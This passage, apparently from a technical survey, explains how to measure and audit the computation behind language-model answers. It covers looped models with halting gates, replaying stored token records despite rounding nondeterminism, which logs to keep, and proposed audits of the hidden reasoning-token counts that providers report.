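Batching adds the remaining iterations, because a batched pass continues until its deepest token has stopped. The per-step model therefore ran 4.40 iterations per pass, although its average token needed 2.83. The mixture model's 8.0 is a deduction from its average of 7.76 iterations per token, out of a maximum of eight. At least 76% of its tokens must run all eight, so a group of 32 will almost certainly include one. The server also processes a prompt's tokens together, which raises the iteration count even for a single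 prompt. Wu and colleagues estimate that the per-step model runs about six iterations for a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

### What the counts mean for one question

The expected count is a forecast, not a measurement of arithmetic. The realized count is closer to a property of the question, since it records where the model read each prediction. But it depends on the threshold, so the counts for two answers are comparable only if the operator used the same threshold for both.

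The batched count measures the executed computation, and it depends partly on the other questions in the batch. In the 370M per-step model, a token that runs 2.83 iterations goes through an average of 19.3 layers, including the eight outside the loop. A token that runs 4.40 iterations goes through 25.6. The same question can take a third more arithmetic when the server processes it with 31 others.

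These figures also show that iterations aren't proportional to arithmetic. A token that runs 2.83 of eight iterations still goes through 48% of the maximum number of layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, split the cost of each token into a fixed part F₀ and a cost Fᵣ per iteration. For an answer of T tokens in which token i runs rᵢ iterations, this gives

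$$C \approx \sum_{i=1}^{T} (F_0 + r_i F_r),$$

plus the growth of attention with context. In an ordinary transformer, every rᵢ is 1 and the sum is again proportional to the token count.

Iterations after a token's exit can still help other tokens, so an operator can't count them all as wasted. In a batched pass, a stopped token keeps running and storing keys and values, which later tokens can use. When Wu and colleagues simulated decoding one sequence at a time, without the keys and values stored after the exit, the 370M per-step model went from 0.022 bits per byte better than the model without a head to 0.035 worse. Reusing the keys and values from the token's last iteration restored nearly all of the advantage.

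### A gate that only moves the readout

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, an open family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Each model runs all its transformer layers up to four times, and its halting head, called an exit gate, uses the cumulative rule above.

Wu and colleagues found that Ouro's released code runs all four iterations for every token before selecting which state to read. A log of its exits would show tokens stopping after two or three iterations, even though the code had run all four.

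*CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for looped Mamba models, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Adding an Ouro-style gate improved accuracy but saved no computation. When the model actually skipped iterations, its predictions became much worse because the running state lacked the skipped updates. After further training with these updates missing, the model could skip about half of its iterations with little loss.

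Even if Ouro actually skipped iterations, it would save little computation at settings that preserve its quality. Wu and colleagues calculated how many of its four iterations the 2.6-billion-parameter model would run at different thresholds. At 50%, where its error was almost the same as with all four, it would run an average of 3.55 iterations per token and 3.96 per pass over 32 tokens. At 90%, it would run an average of 3.998 per token.

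The way Zhu and colleagues train the gate may contribute to this. In a second training stage, they freeze the rest of the model and teach the gate to continue if the latest iteration reduced the loss. The target probability of continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big),$$

where I is the reduction in loss, with increases counted as zero, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues describe a target near 0 as a signal to exit, but with these constants w can't fall below 0.44. A gate that matched its targets exactly would stop with a probability of at most 56% each time. Two such chances add up to 81%, which is still not enough for a 90% threshold.

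### Do exits track difficulty?

The most detailed evidence for Ouro comes from Wu and colleagues. They set the threshold of the 2.6-billion-parameter model to 5%, so that tokens stopped at different iterations, and grouped the tokens by where they stopped. They then measured the prediction error, in nats, after every iteration. An error of 0 means the model was certain of the correct token.

| Gate stopped after | Share of tokens | Error after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
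|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 iterations | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 iterations | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 iterations | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In the middle two rows, the last iteration before the exit reduced the error by more than 1.5 nats, and the next one would have reduced it by less than 0.05. The gate stopped tokens almost exactly where further iterations no longer helped. Tokens that got more iterations also had a higher final error, so they were harder to predict.

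Training may have produced part of this pattern by contributing to the very high errors on the left of the lower rows. Ouro's first training stage weights each iteration's loss by the probability of stopping there, so if the gate is likely to stop at the third iteration, training does little to improve the prediction after the first. The table also shows how hard the next token is to predict, rather than how hard the question is. For example, the name of a character in a new story is hard to predict but takes no reasoning.

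Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on MMLU exam questions. With an average of 2.5 iterations, accuracy was 66% once the gate had gone through both training stages and about 64% after only the first. With a fixed number of iterations, accuracy was 60.4% for two and 66.7% for three, so answering half the questions with each would give about 63.6%. At an average of 2.5 iterations, the first-stage gate was therefore hardly better than a fixed schedule, and the second stage added about two percentage points.

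Wu and colleagues tested the exits in their own models by shuffling them. In the 140M per-step model, they kept the same set of iteration counts but assigned them to tokens at random. This raised the model's error by 0.008 bits per byte, about two fifths of its advantage over the model without a halting head. The exits therefore contained some information about which tokens needed more iterations, but most of the advantage came from the model losing little quality whichever depth it stopped at.

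#### Other triggers

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model from 2025, has no halting head. Wu and colleagues describe it as stopping work on a token once successive iterations give nearly the same predictions, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is close to measuring settling depth while the model runs, except that each prediction is compared with the previous one because the final one doesn't exist yet. A prediction that changes slowly but steadily could pass the test too early. Zhu and colleagues tried a related rule on Ouro, stopping when the hidden state changed little between iterations, and it scored within one or two points of their best gate on MMLU. What such rules detect depends on the training data, as with the looped models trained on children's stories and on web pages.

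In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to estimate whether the first pass has predicted the wrong token, and give the token another iteration if an error seems likely enough. To see how much such a rule could improve accuracy, they first gave every token a second iteration in an Ouro-style model. This corrected 8.7% of predictions and introduced errors in 2.1%, raising accuracy from 73.1% to 79.7%. Repeating only the tokens that were wrong the first time raised it to 81.8%, because this kept the corrections and avoided the new errors. That rule can't be used when the model is generating new text, because it requires the correct token in advance.

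Fu and colleagues trained a network that skips the second iteration for 93% of tokens. The resulting model is about four percentage points more accurate on reasoning benchmarks than models that always iterate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network's choices, because they also changed how attention works across iterations. Each token gets at most two iterations and the average is 1.07, so the number of tokens remains a good guide to the computation.

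*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate value between 0 and 1 and stops iterating on a token when the value falls below 0.0001. The gate also scales each iteration's update to the token, so a token stops only when the update would have been close to zero anyway. Song and colleagues report that tokens with a higher prediction error get more iterations and that learned exits perform better than fixed ones at equal computation. They report using about 10% less computation, but their results tables list 3.7 to 3.8 times the computation of a single pass instead of 4 times, a reduction of 5% to 8%.

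#### When the exits say nothing about the question

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found that an exit gate can collapse early in training, stopping nearly every token after the first iteration. The prediction loss still looked normal, so they recommend monitoring the exits directly. ACT has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues trained it with seven penalties for extra iterations, and only two made the depth vary noticeably between tokens. With weaker penalties, almost every token ran nearly eight iterations, and with stronger ones, the exit rule stopped every token after one iteration.

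An operator should therefore look at the distribution of exits over many questions before interpreting the exits for any one question. If nearly all tokens stop at the same iteration, the exits reflect the training settings. If the exits vary, the operator can then check whether tokens of the same kind get more iterations in harder versions of a question, since a different mix of words can by itself change the average number of iterations.

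In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) set the number of iterations themselves and found that more iterations generally improved accuracy on tasks that required several tool calls. This suggests that such tasks as a whole benefit from greater depth, but not that a gate would identify them.

### Making early exits save time

Removing tokens from a batch as they stop computing doesn't necessarily speed up generation. When Wu and colleagues tried this with 32 sequences, generation ran at only 84% to 87% of the speed of an ordinary batched pass. At that size, an iteration takes about as long for a few tokens as for all 32, mainly because the hardware has to read the same weights either way.

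Schwethelm and colleagues solve this by refilling the batch after each iteration, replacing tokens that have stopped with tokens from other requests. A token in its first iteration can share a pass with one in its third because both use the same weights. The gate's result is normally available only when an iteration ends, so the hardware would have to wait while the software prepares the next batch. The researchers therefore use the gate to determine one iteration ahead whether a token will stop, so every token runs at least two iterations.

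At selected thresholds, Ouro generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did with all four iterations. Huginn, limited to 16 iterations in these tests, ran 1.30 to 1.37 times as fast as at full depth, but it did best without refilling because half of its layers are outside the loop. The experiments replayed exit decisions recorded in advance, so they test the scheduling, not the quality of the answers. To reach a speedup of 1.53, Ouro must average at most about 2.6 iterations per token. At the 3.55 iterations that preserved the larger Ouro model's quality in the test by Wu and colleagues, the speedup could be at most 1.13.

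This kind of scheduling also makes it easier to attribute computation to a question. If tokens leave the batch when they stop, the number of iterations each one runs depends on the gate's decisions rather than on the token in the batch that needs the most iterations.

### Leading models and reasoning in hidden states

Kahn reports that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, but looping doesn't necessarily mean that the amount of computation varies per token. OpenAI could run the same number of iterations for every token, and there are practical reasons to do so. Zhu and colleagues found that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, are designed for a fixed path through the model, which hindered their attempt to train Ouro further with early exits. Marchenko and colleagues converted an existing Qwen model into a looped one and evaluated it with exactly two iterations per token.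 With a fixed number of iterations, token count is as good a measure for comparing two answers from the same model as it is for an ordinary transformer.

If the number of iterations varies, customers can't correct for it, because none of the usage records described earlier includes it. For Ouro, computation per token could vary by up to a factor of four, although the differences partly average out over a long answer. If Ouro actually skipped iterations at the 50% threshold, assuming four iterations for every token would overestimate total computation by about 13%. The error could be larger if a provider changed the number of iterations for all tokens, for instance in a new version or at a different effort setting. Computation could then double without any change in the token count.

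The added iterations can do work that would otherwise require written steps. Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers to solve nested arithmetic problems without a reasoning trace. On the longest problems, with 24 operations, a three-layer model was right 11.0% of the time when it ran its layers once and 92.2% when it ran them four times. A model with 12 separate layers, which uses as much computation per token as the three-layer model run four times, was right 34.8% of the time. All three used the same number of tokens, so counting tokens would not have revealed the added computation that improved accuracy.

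Looping increases the number of sequential steps a model performs per token. The larger Ouro model has 48 layers, so with four iterations each token passes through 192, compared with 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. Ouro still does only about a seventh as much arithmetic per token, because it has far fewer parameters.

Extra iterations don't always add useful computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model trained for reasoning solved 0.3% of AIME 2025 problems with one iteration, 25% with two and 46% with four, the number used in training. With eight, it solved 38%.

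Looped models still generate ordinary tokens between iterations, so their token counts are somewhat related to how much computation they use. The relation is weaker in models like Coconut, which Zhu and colleagues describe as feeding the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input in place of a token. Each such step takes a full forward pass but produces no text, so if a server counts only generated tokens, its count would leave out those steps.

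## Recovering the measurements from stored records

Operators usually have to explain an answer after the model has given it, when the activations behind it no longer exist. Saving them all would be impractical. In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token at each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 1.3 megabytes per token, or 18 gigabytes for a trace of 14,000 tokens. The tokens fit into 56 kilobytes, and operators who have the model's weights can use the tokens to recompute most of the activations.

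### Why the tokens are enough

In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, chance enters only at the sampling step, where the software picks the next token. Everything else is arithmetic on the weights and the tokens so far. If x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to position t and θ stands for the weights, the residual stream after layer l is

$$h_{t,l} = F_l(x_1, \dots, x_t;\, \theta).$$

Replay feeds the stored prompt and output back through the same model, which reproduces the original internal states apart from small rounding differences. How the software picked each token doesn't matter, because the record already contains the token. Since all the tokens are known, replay needs only a single prefill pass, which is several times as fast as the original decoding. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the later tokens in the pass don't affect it.

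Replay recovers every measure that only reads internal states: confidence, settling depth, DTR, probe readings, and the correlational tests of effective depth. Measures that require skipping a layer or patching an activation need extra passes over the same tokens.

Forced answers require the model to generate a little new text, because it did not give an answer at each cut in the original run.

A baseline of repeated runs requires generating new answers, because the record of one answer doesn't show how much other answers vary. The same runs can serve as a baseline for both DTR and token count if the operator also records their intermediate states.

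### Running the prompt again is not replay

Sending the old prompt again at temperature zero may not reproduce the original output, so measurements of the new run may not apply to the old one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different outputs. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

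Such small differences can greatly change the length of a reasoning trace. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 problems at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of the output length for a single problem averaged more than 9,000 tokens. For two models without reasoning training, the average was at most about 200.

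The cause is rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order depends on how the software divides the work among processor cores, which depends on how many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that a server repeats its results exactly when it receives the same set of requests, so the hardware isn't behaving randomly. But a single user can't control the requests that other users send.

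The effect is also hard to predict. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt on Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four batches. The output differed from the solo run starting at token 58 in the batch of 8, but was the same in the batch of 32 and in both batches of 128.

Replay avoids the worst of this because it reuses the stored tokens. A rounding difference at token 103 still changes the activations slightly, but it can't change the tokens that follow.

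### How closely a replay matches

A replay may not be exact, even on the same machine. When a model decodes its 1,000th token, the keys and values of the previous 999 are already in the cache, but a prefill pass computes all 1,000 together. Some attention software adds up cached and new entries separately, so the order of the additions changes.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test called Token-DiFR that measures how well a replay matches the original. It uses the fact that many servers sample by adding random noise to each token's score and picking the highest total:

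$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The noise comes from a random number generator, so anyone with the seed (the generator's starting value) can reproduce it. The replay then predicts which token the server should have picked. If the stored token differs from the predicted one, the test measures how far the stored token's total falls below the predicted token's.

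Karvonen and colleagues generated text under various conditions and replayed it in one reference setup, an H200 GPU with 16-bit weights. The table gives the percentage of tokens that matched. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the other two are dense.

| How the text was generated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference setup | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Different GPU type | 99 | 99 | 97 |
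| Different serving software | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Different seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

The paper reports that over 98% of tokens match when the seed is shared. This holds for the dense models but not for the mixture-of-experts model on a different GPU or with different software. The figure is also less impressive given that 76% to 85% of tokens match even with the wrong seed, because most tokens in ordinary text are so predictable that the noise rarely changes them.

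Operators mainly use the match rate to check the record. If a replay of a dense model matches only 92% of tokens, the recorded precision may be wrong, and a rate near 79% suggests the wrong seed. These differences are easy to see in long traces. In a 14,000-token trace, a 99% match rate means about 140 mismatches, and a 97% rate means about 420.

### Whether the readings survive the noise

A replay that matches almost every token could still give different probe readings. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested this with 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified movie reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri changed the batch size and the number format and counted how often a probe's classification of the same example changed.

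In bfloat16, a new batch size typically moved the activations by about 1%. Across all the changes of batch size and number format, 0.08% of verdicts changed at the end of the prompt and 0.12% to 0.15% at generated tokens, as long as the text stayed the same. When the two runs generated different text, 12.9% of verdicts had changed by the 20th token. Khatri therefore recommends running the generated text through the model again before applying a probe, which amounts to replay.

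The experiment compared decoding runs only with each other, not with prefill, and used batches of at most 16. The two tasks were also fairly easy, and a probe that has to find a commitment point may be less certain and so less stable. Even at a rate of 0.15%, a probe that reads each of 700 sentences in a long trace has about a 65% chance of at least one changed verdict, assuming the changes are independent. It is therefore safer to place the commitment point where several readings in a row agree.

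No one seems to have published a similar test for settling depth or DTR. The closest evidence comes from Brauer and colleagues, who repeated a logit lens analysis of DeepSeek V3 on 1,000 examples with 8-bit weights instead of 4-bit ones and found the same overall pattern across layers and positions. This is encouraging because, judging by the match rates in the table, storing weights in 4 bits disturbs a model more than changing the hardware or software does. But a pattern averaged over many examples can hide shifts at single tokens, and DTR depends on whether single tokens cross a threshold.

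DTR is probably more stable than the settling depths it is computed from, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A replay that moved 1% of 14,000 tokens across the cutoff would change DTR by one percentage point if they all moved in the same direction, but by only about 0.1 points if the directions were random. An operator can measure the actual effect by replaying a few dozen stored answers at two batch sizes.

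### Making the computation repeatable

Operators who need exact agreement can use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order however many requests it processes at once. For attention over 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the sum into four parts of 250 when the GPU has idle cores and into fewer parts when the GPU is busy. A batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of the same size, for example three of 256 and one of 232 for the remainder.

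With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with Qwen3-8B, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The serving program SGLang has a similar mode, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports is about 34% slower on average. Identical results are guaranteed only on the same hardware and software, so the operator has to keep a matching machine available.

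Another option is to compute in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors much smaller. When Yuan and colleagues did this, output lengths no longer varied on AIME 2024. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the reasoning models' output lengths still had a standard deviation of about 140 tokens.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) goes further and replaces floating-point numbers with integers, whose sum is the same in any order. The output was identical to the last bit on two types of processor, and when three machines shared a model with 107 billion parameters. But an integer version of a model can exactly replay only answers that it generated itself. In a test with a small Qwen model of half a billion parameters, the integer version's top prediction differed from the floating-point version's at 3 of 512 positions. The integer version is also slow, taking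 11 seconds to process those 512 tokens.

An operator can also check an answer by regenerating part of it on an identical machine. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) regenerated the last 50 tokens of a 792-token response in 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the whole response. Regenerating the last 400 tokens took 20 seconds, so the time saved comes from checking fewer tokens. A prefill pass covers every position, so it is better suited to measuring a whole trace.

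### Expert choices and early exits

In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can change which weights process a token. If two experts are almost tied for the last place in the router's selection, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one it picks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 math problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and ran the same tokens through a separate training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

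They then recorded the original choices and imposed them on the second program. This halved the divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, bringing it close to the level of a dense model. Replay in the original software should need less correction, judging by the almost 100% match rate in Karvonen and colleagues' reference setup.

Matching tokens don't prove that the same experts ran. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that two experts can produce identical outputs for a given input, so the token probabilities can't be used to tell which one ran. An operator who needs to know has to log the choices. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so the log takes 384 bytes per token, or about 5 megabytes for a 14,000-token trace. Calculating the amount of arithmetic doesn't require the log, because every token uses the same number of experts.

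Replaying a looped model or a model with layer exit can change the amount of computation. A token whose halting probabilities add up to almost exactly the threshold may stop one iteration earlier or later in a replay. The number of iterations a server ran for a whole batch also depended on the other requests, so replaying one request alone cannot recover it. The log should contain both the exit decision and the number of iterations the server ran, because the two can differ, as they do in Ouro. For a model that feeds hidden states back in place of tokens, the operator also needs the number of hidden steps and has to rerun them one by one. Rounding errors can build up from step to step because there are no stored tokens in between to keep the replay on the original path.

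### What to store

The most important record is the list of token identifiers, the numbers the model actually processed. Saved text can't fully replace this list because the tokenizer may split a word differently from the way the model generated it. For example, the model may generate "unloading" as "un" and "loading", while the tokenizer splits it another way. This shifts all later positions, so the replay runs on a sequence the model never processed. Saved text may also lack the markers around the reasoning trace.

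The record also has to include the complete prompt, with system instructions, earlier turns, tool descriptions and the result of every tool call. Without them, neither a replay nor a fair baseline is possible. Formatting matters too. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their divergence from the reference. Tool results are the easiest part to lose, because a web page or database may have changed by the time someone asks about the answer.

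The operator must keep the model's weights and tokenizer and record its precision, because a replay on a newer version would measure a different model. Precision also affects baselines. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that storing weights in fewer bits lengthens reasoning traces. It suggests that the added noise matters most where the model is uncertain, and can tip the choice toward a word like "Wait", which starts another line of reasoning. If the logged answer came from a 4-bit model and the baseline from a 16-bit one, the answer would look unusually long just because of the difference in precision.

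The operator can replay a record without the sampling settings or the seed, but needs the temperature and effort setting to reproduce the conditions for new runs, and the seed to check the record using the token match.

Discarded samples, draft tokens and cache hits leave no trace in the answer, so the executed computation can't be recovered unless the server logs them. For speculative decoding, Karvonen and colleagues propose logging whether each token was accepted from the draft model, resampled after a rejection, or added after the large model had accepted the whole draft.

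The law requires little of the information needed for replay. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to log events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match, and it doesn't mention tokens, seeds or model activations. A log with the time, the request and the final answer might therefore satisfy the Act but be useless for replay.

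### What can be recovered

| Measure | Access needed | Record needed | Recoverable afterwards? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token count | Usage record | The count or the token identifiers | Yes, by reading it | How much reasoning text the model generated |
| Total arithmetic | Model dimensions and server logs | Token counts, drafts, discarded samples, cache hits | Only if logged | The executed computation |
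| Length relative to a baseline | Ability to run the model | Full prompt, tool results, version, settings | Only through new runs | Whether the question usually takes this long |
| Commitment point | Weights | Token identifiers, version | Yes, with short new answers | How much of the trace came before the answer settled |
| Probe readings | Weights and a trained probe | Token identifiers, version | Yes, by replay | How early the activations predict the answer |
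| Confidence | Weights | Token identifiers, version | Yes, by replay | How certain the model was of its tokens |
| Settling depth and DTR | Weights | Token identifiers, version | Yes, by replay, but stability is untested | How late predictions settle |
| Effective depth | Weights | Token identifiers, version | Yes, with extra passes for some tests | How the model uses its layers, with little about one question |
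| Expert choices | Weights and serving software | Routing log | Only approximately without the log | Which weights processed each token |
| Exits and iterations | Weights and serving software | Exit log and iterations run | Exits approximately, batched iterations only if logged | How many layers ran on each token |

### A 14,000-token trace

All the numbers in this case are invented. A freight company uses a dense model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B to assign customs codes. Its software looks up candidate codes in a database and adds them to the prompt. One question with a 1,000-token prompt took 14,000 reasoning tokens, while similar questions take about 2,000.

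| Record | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 14,000, compared with the usual 2,000 | The model generated seven times as much reasoning |
| Log of discarded samples | One rejected attempt of 6,000 tokens | The arithmetic was 7.6 times the usual amount |
| Token identifiers, weights and seed | 99% of tokens match in a replay | The record names the right model and precision |
| Token identifiers and weights | Forced answers last change at token 3,200 | 77% of the trace came after the answer had settled |
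| Full prompt and settings | 20 new runs typically take 5,200 tokens | The question usually takes 2.6 times as long as similar ones |
| The same prompt with one edit | 20 new runs typically take 2,300 tokens | The edited passage causes most of that excess |

Without the log of discarded samples, the operator would have calculated about 2,400 trillion operations, or 5.5 times the usual 430 trillion. That figure would have left out another 900 trillion operations from the attempt that failed a format check and was rejected.

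The commitment point also needs to be compared with those for similar questions. If their answers typically settle at token 900, a commitment point of 3,200 is 3.6 times the usual number, so unnecessary text at the end doesn't fully explain the long trace. The replay also gives a DTR of 12%, compared with 15% for similar answers. This is at most a weak sign that the answer is wrong, and it doesn't help explain the length.

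The new runs split the sevenfold excess into two factors. The question accounts for a factor of 2.6, and the remaining factor of 2.7 is specific to the logged run. If the logarithms of the run lengths have a standard deviation of 0.45, about 1.4% of runs on this question would be at least as long as the logged one. The operator picked this answer out of thousands because of its length, so a run this long isn't surprising.

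The edit explains the first factor. The database returned two tables with different codes for the same product. When the operator deletes the outdated one, the typical trace shrinks by more than half and is then only slightly longer than for similar questions.

This explanation depends on the stored lookup result. Suppose the company had saved only the user's question, and someone had since removed the outdated table from the database. New runs would then take about 2,300 tokens, and the logged run would be six times as long as a typical one. A run that long would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100,000. The operator might look for a fault in the model or the server, although the outdated table had caused the long run.

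## Checking a token count that a provider reports

Customers of a closed model can't replay an answer, because they have neither the weights nor the full trace. They see only their prompt, the answer and a count of hidden reasoning tokens produced by the provider's own software. A provider that bills by the token earns more when this count is higher, and even an honest provider's software can miscount. Researchers have proposed several checks but have tested them only on simulated misreporting.

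### Why the text does not settle the number

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a usage record from OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of 2,950 output tokens are reasoning tokens. The customer can count only the other 326, and only roughly. Answers of similar length can follow reasoning traces of very different lengths, as the AIME lottery question showed, so a false reasoning count would not stand out.

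Even visible text can have more than one token count, because a model can split the same word in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which can be two tokens ("Dam", "ascus") or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus").

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only this kind gives a provider no reason to report splitting the text into more tokens than it did. It works for visible text, but customers can't count the characters of a hidden trace either.

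*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical audit for visible text. For each response i, the auditor estimates the average number of tokens the model would use for that text and subtracts it from the reported number, which gives Eᵢ. A running score starts at 1 and changes with every response:

$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda_i E_i).$$

If the provider is honest and the estimate is unbiased, Eᵢ averages zero and the score doesn't tend to grow. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20. If λ is 0.01 and every report is ten tokens too high, the score grows by 10% with each response and passes 20 after 32 responses. To compute the estimate, the auditor needs both the text and the model's token probabilities.

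### CoIn: a hash tree over the hidden trace

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed a check in which a third-party auditor examines a hidden trace without reading most of it.

1. The provider cuts the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. Using a model that the auditor chose, it turns every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects meaning.
2. The provider joins each token's embedding with that of its block and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data change at all.
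3. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. The auditor receives this root.
4. The customer picks about 30% of the blocks. For a tenth of the tokens in each, the provider hands over the embeddings and the hashes needed to recompute the root. If the result differs from the original root, the data don't match what the provider hashed.
5. Two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the scores are too low, the customer opens more blocks, and if the trace still fails at the end, the customer can ask for the original text.

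A trace of 4,800 tokens has 19 blocks. Opening six of them reveals about 150 tokens, or 3% of the trace, and each token comes with 13 hashes. Building the tree takes the provider almost no computation.

The tree prevents the provider from changing the trace later, but it doesn't show where the tokens came from, so detecting padding depends on the relevance scores. They caught up to 94.7% of padded traces on average, but only when the padding was three times as long as the real trace, which raises the count to four times its true value. When 10% of the tokens were forged, the detection rate was 40.1%.

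The network that compares blocks with the answer also rejected about 12% of genuine samples. Sun and colleagues attribute these rejections to real reasoning that doesn't contribute directly to the answer. An honest provider could therefore fail the check more often if its model explores many dead ends.

CoIn requires a trustworthy auditor and a cooperative provider. It also relies on the provider to hash the trace that the model actually generated.

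### PALACE: predicting the length

Wang and colleagues' own method, PALACE, needs no access to the hidden trace during an audit. The provider first releases a set of prompts with their full traces and answers. The auditor uses these to train a small language model, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to predict the length of a trace from the prompt and the answer. During training, a prediction ŷ for a trace of y tokens earns the reward

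$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y}\right).$$

A second small model recognizes the subject of a question and selects a version of the predictor trained for that subject. The auditor flags the reported count if it is too far from the prediction.

Wang and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if it is within 33% of the true length. These are the results with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, alongside those of a simple predictor that uses only the prompt and answer lengths.

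| Questions | Accurate, lengths only | Accurate, PALACE | PALACE's error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.9% | 87.3% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 27.1% | 62.4% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 45.0% | 59.9% | 5.6% |
| Medical | 45.0% | 59.1% | 13.6% |

The content of a question and answer helps to predict the token count, but random variation between runs limits the accuracy of any prediction. GPT-5 Mini's counts have an average coefficient of variation of 0.38. If counts with that much variation follow a lognormal distribution, even a perfect prediction of the typical count would be within 33% of the actual count in only about 65% of runs.

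PALACE is therefore better suited to checking a monthly bill than a single answer, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a total. It is least useful for the answers an operator is most likely to ask about. In the invented contract example, such a check would probably flag the logged count, which was correct but more than twice the prediction.

The customer has to trust that the released traces are genuine and typical of the service. The predictor also takes the answer as input, and the provider controls that too.

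### IMMACULATE: proofs for a random sample

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a provider gains little unless it cheats often. An auditor can then demand strong evidence for a few requests and ignore the rest.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to run.
2. For every response, it records the scores from which the model chose each token, and sends the customer a hash of this record.
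3. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones. Once a response arrives, the auditor reveals itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the published model over the same tokens and proves how far its probabilities differ from the recorded ones at each step. The proof also has to establish that the answer and the token count follow from the recorded choices.
5. The auditor flags the response if too many steps show a large difference.

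Rounding normally causes small differences. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 16-bit precision, the distance between the two sets of probabilities exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at 0.017% of steps. The share was 1.7% when the server used 8-bit precision and 11% when it ran an 8-billion-parameter model instead.

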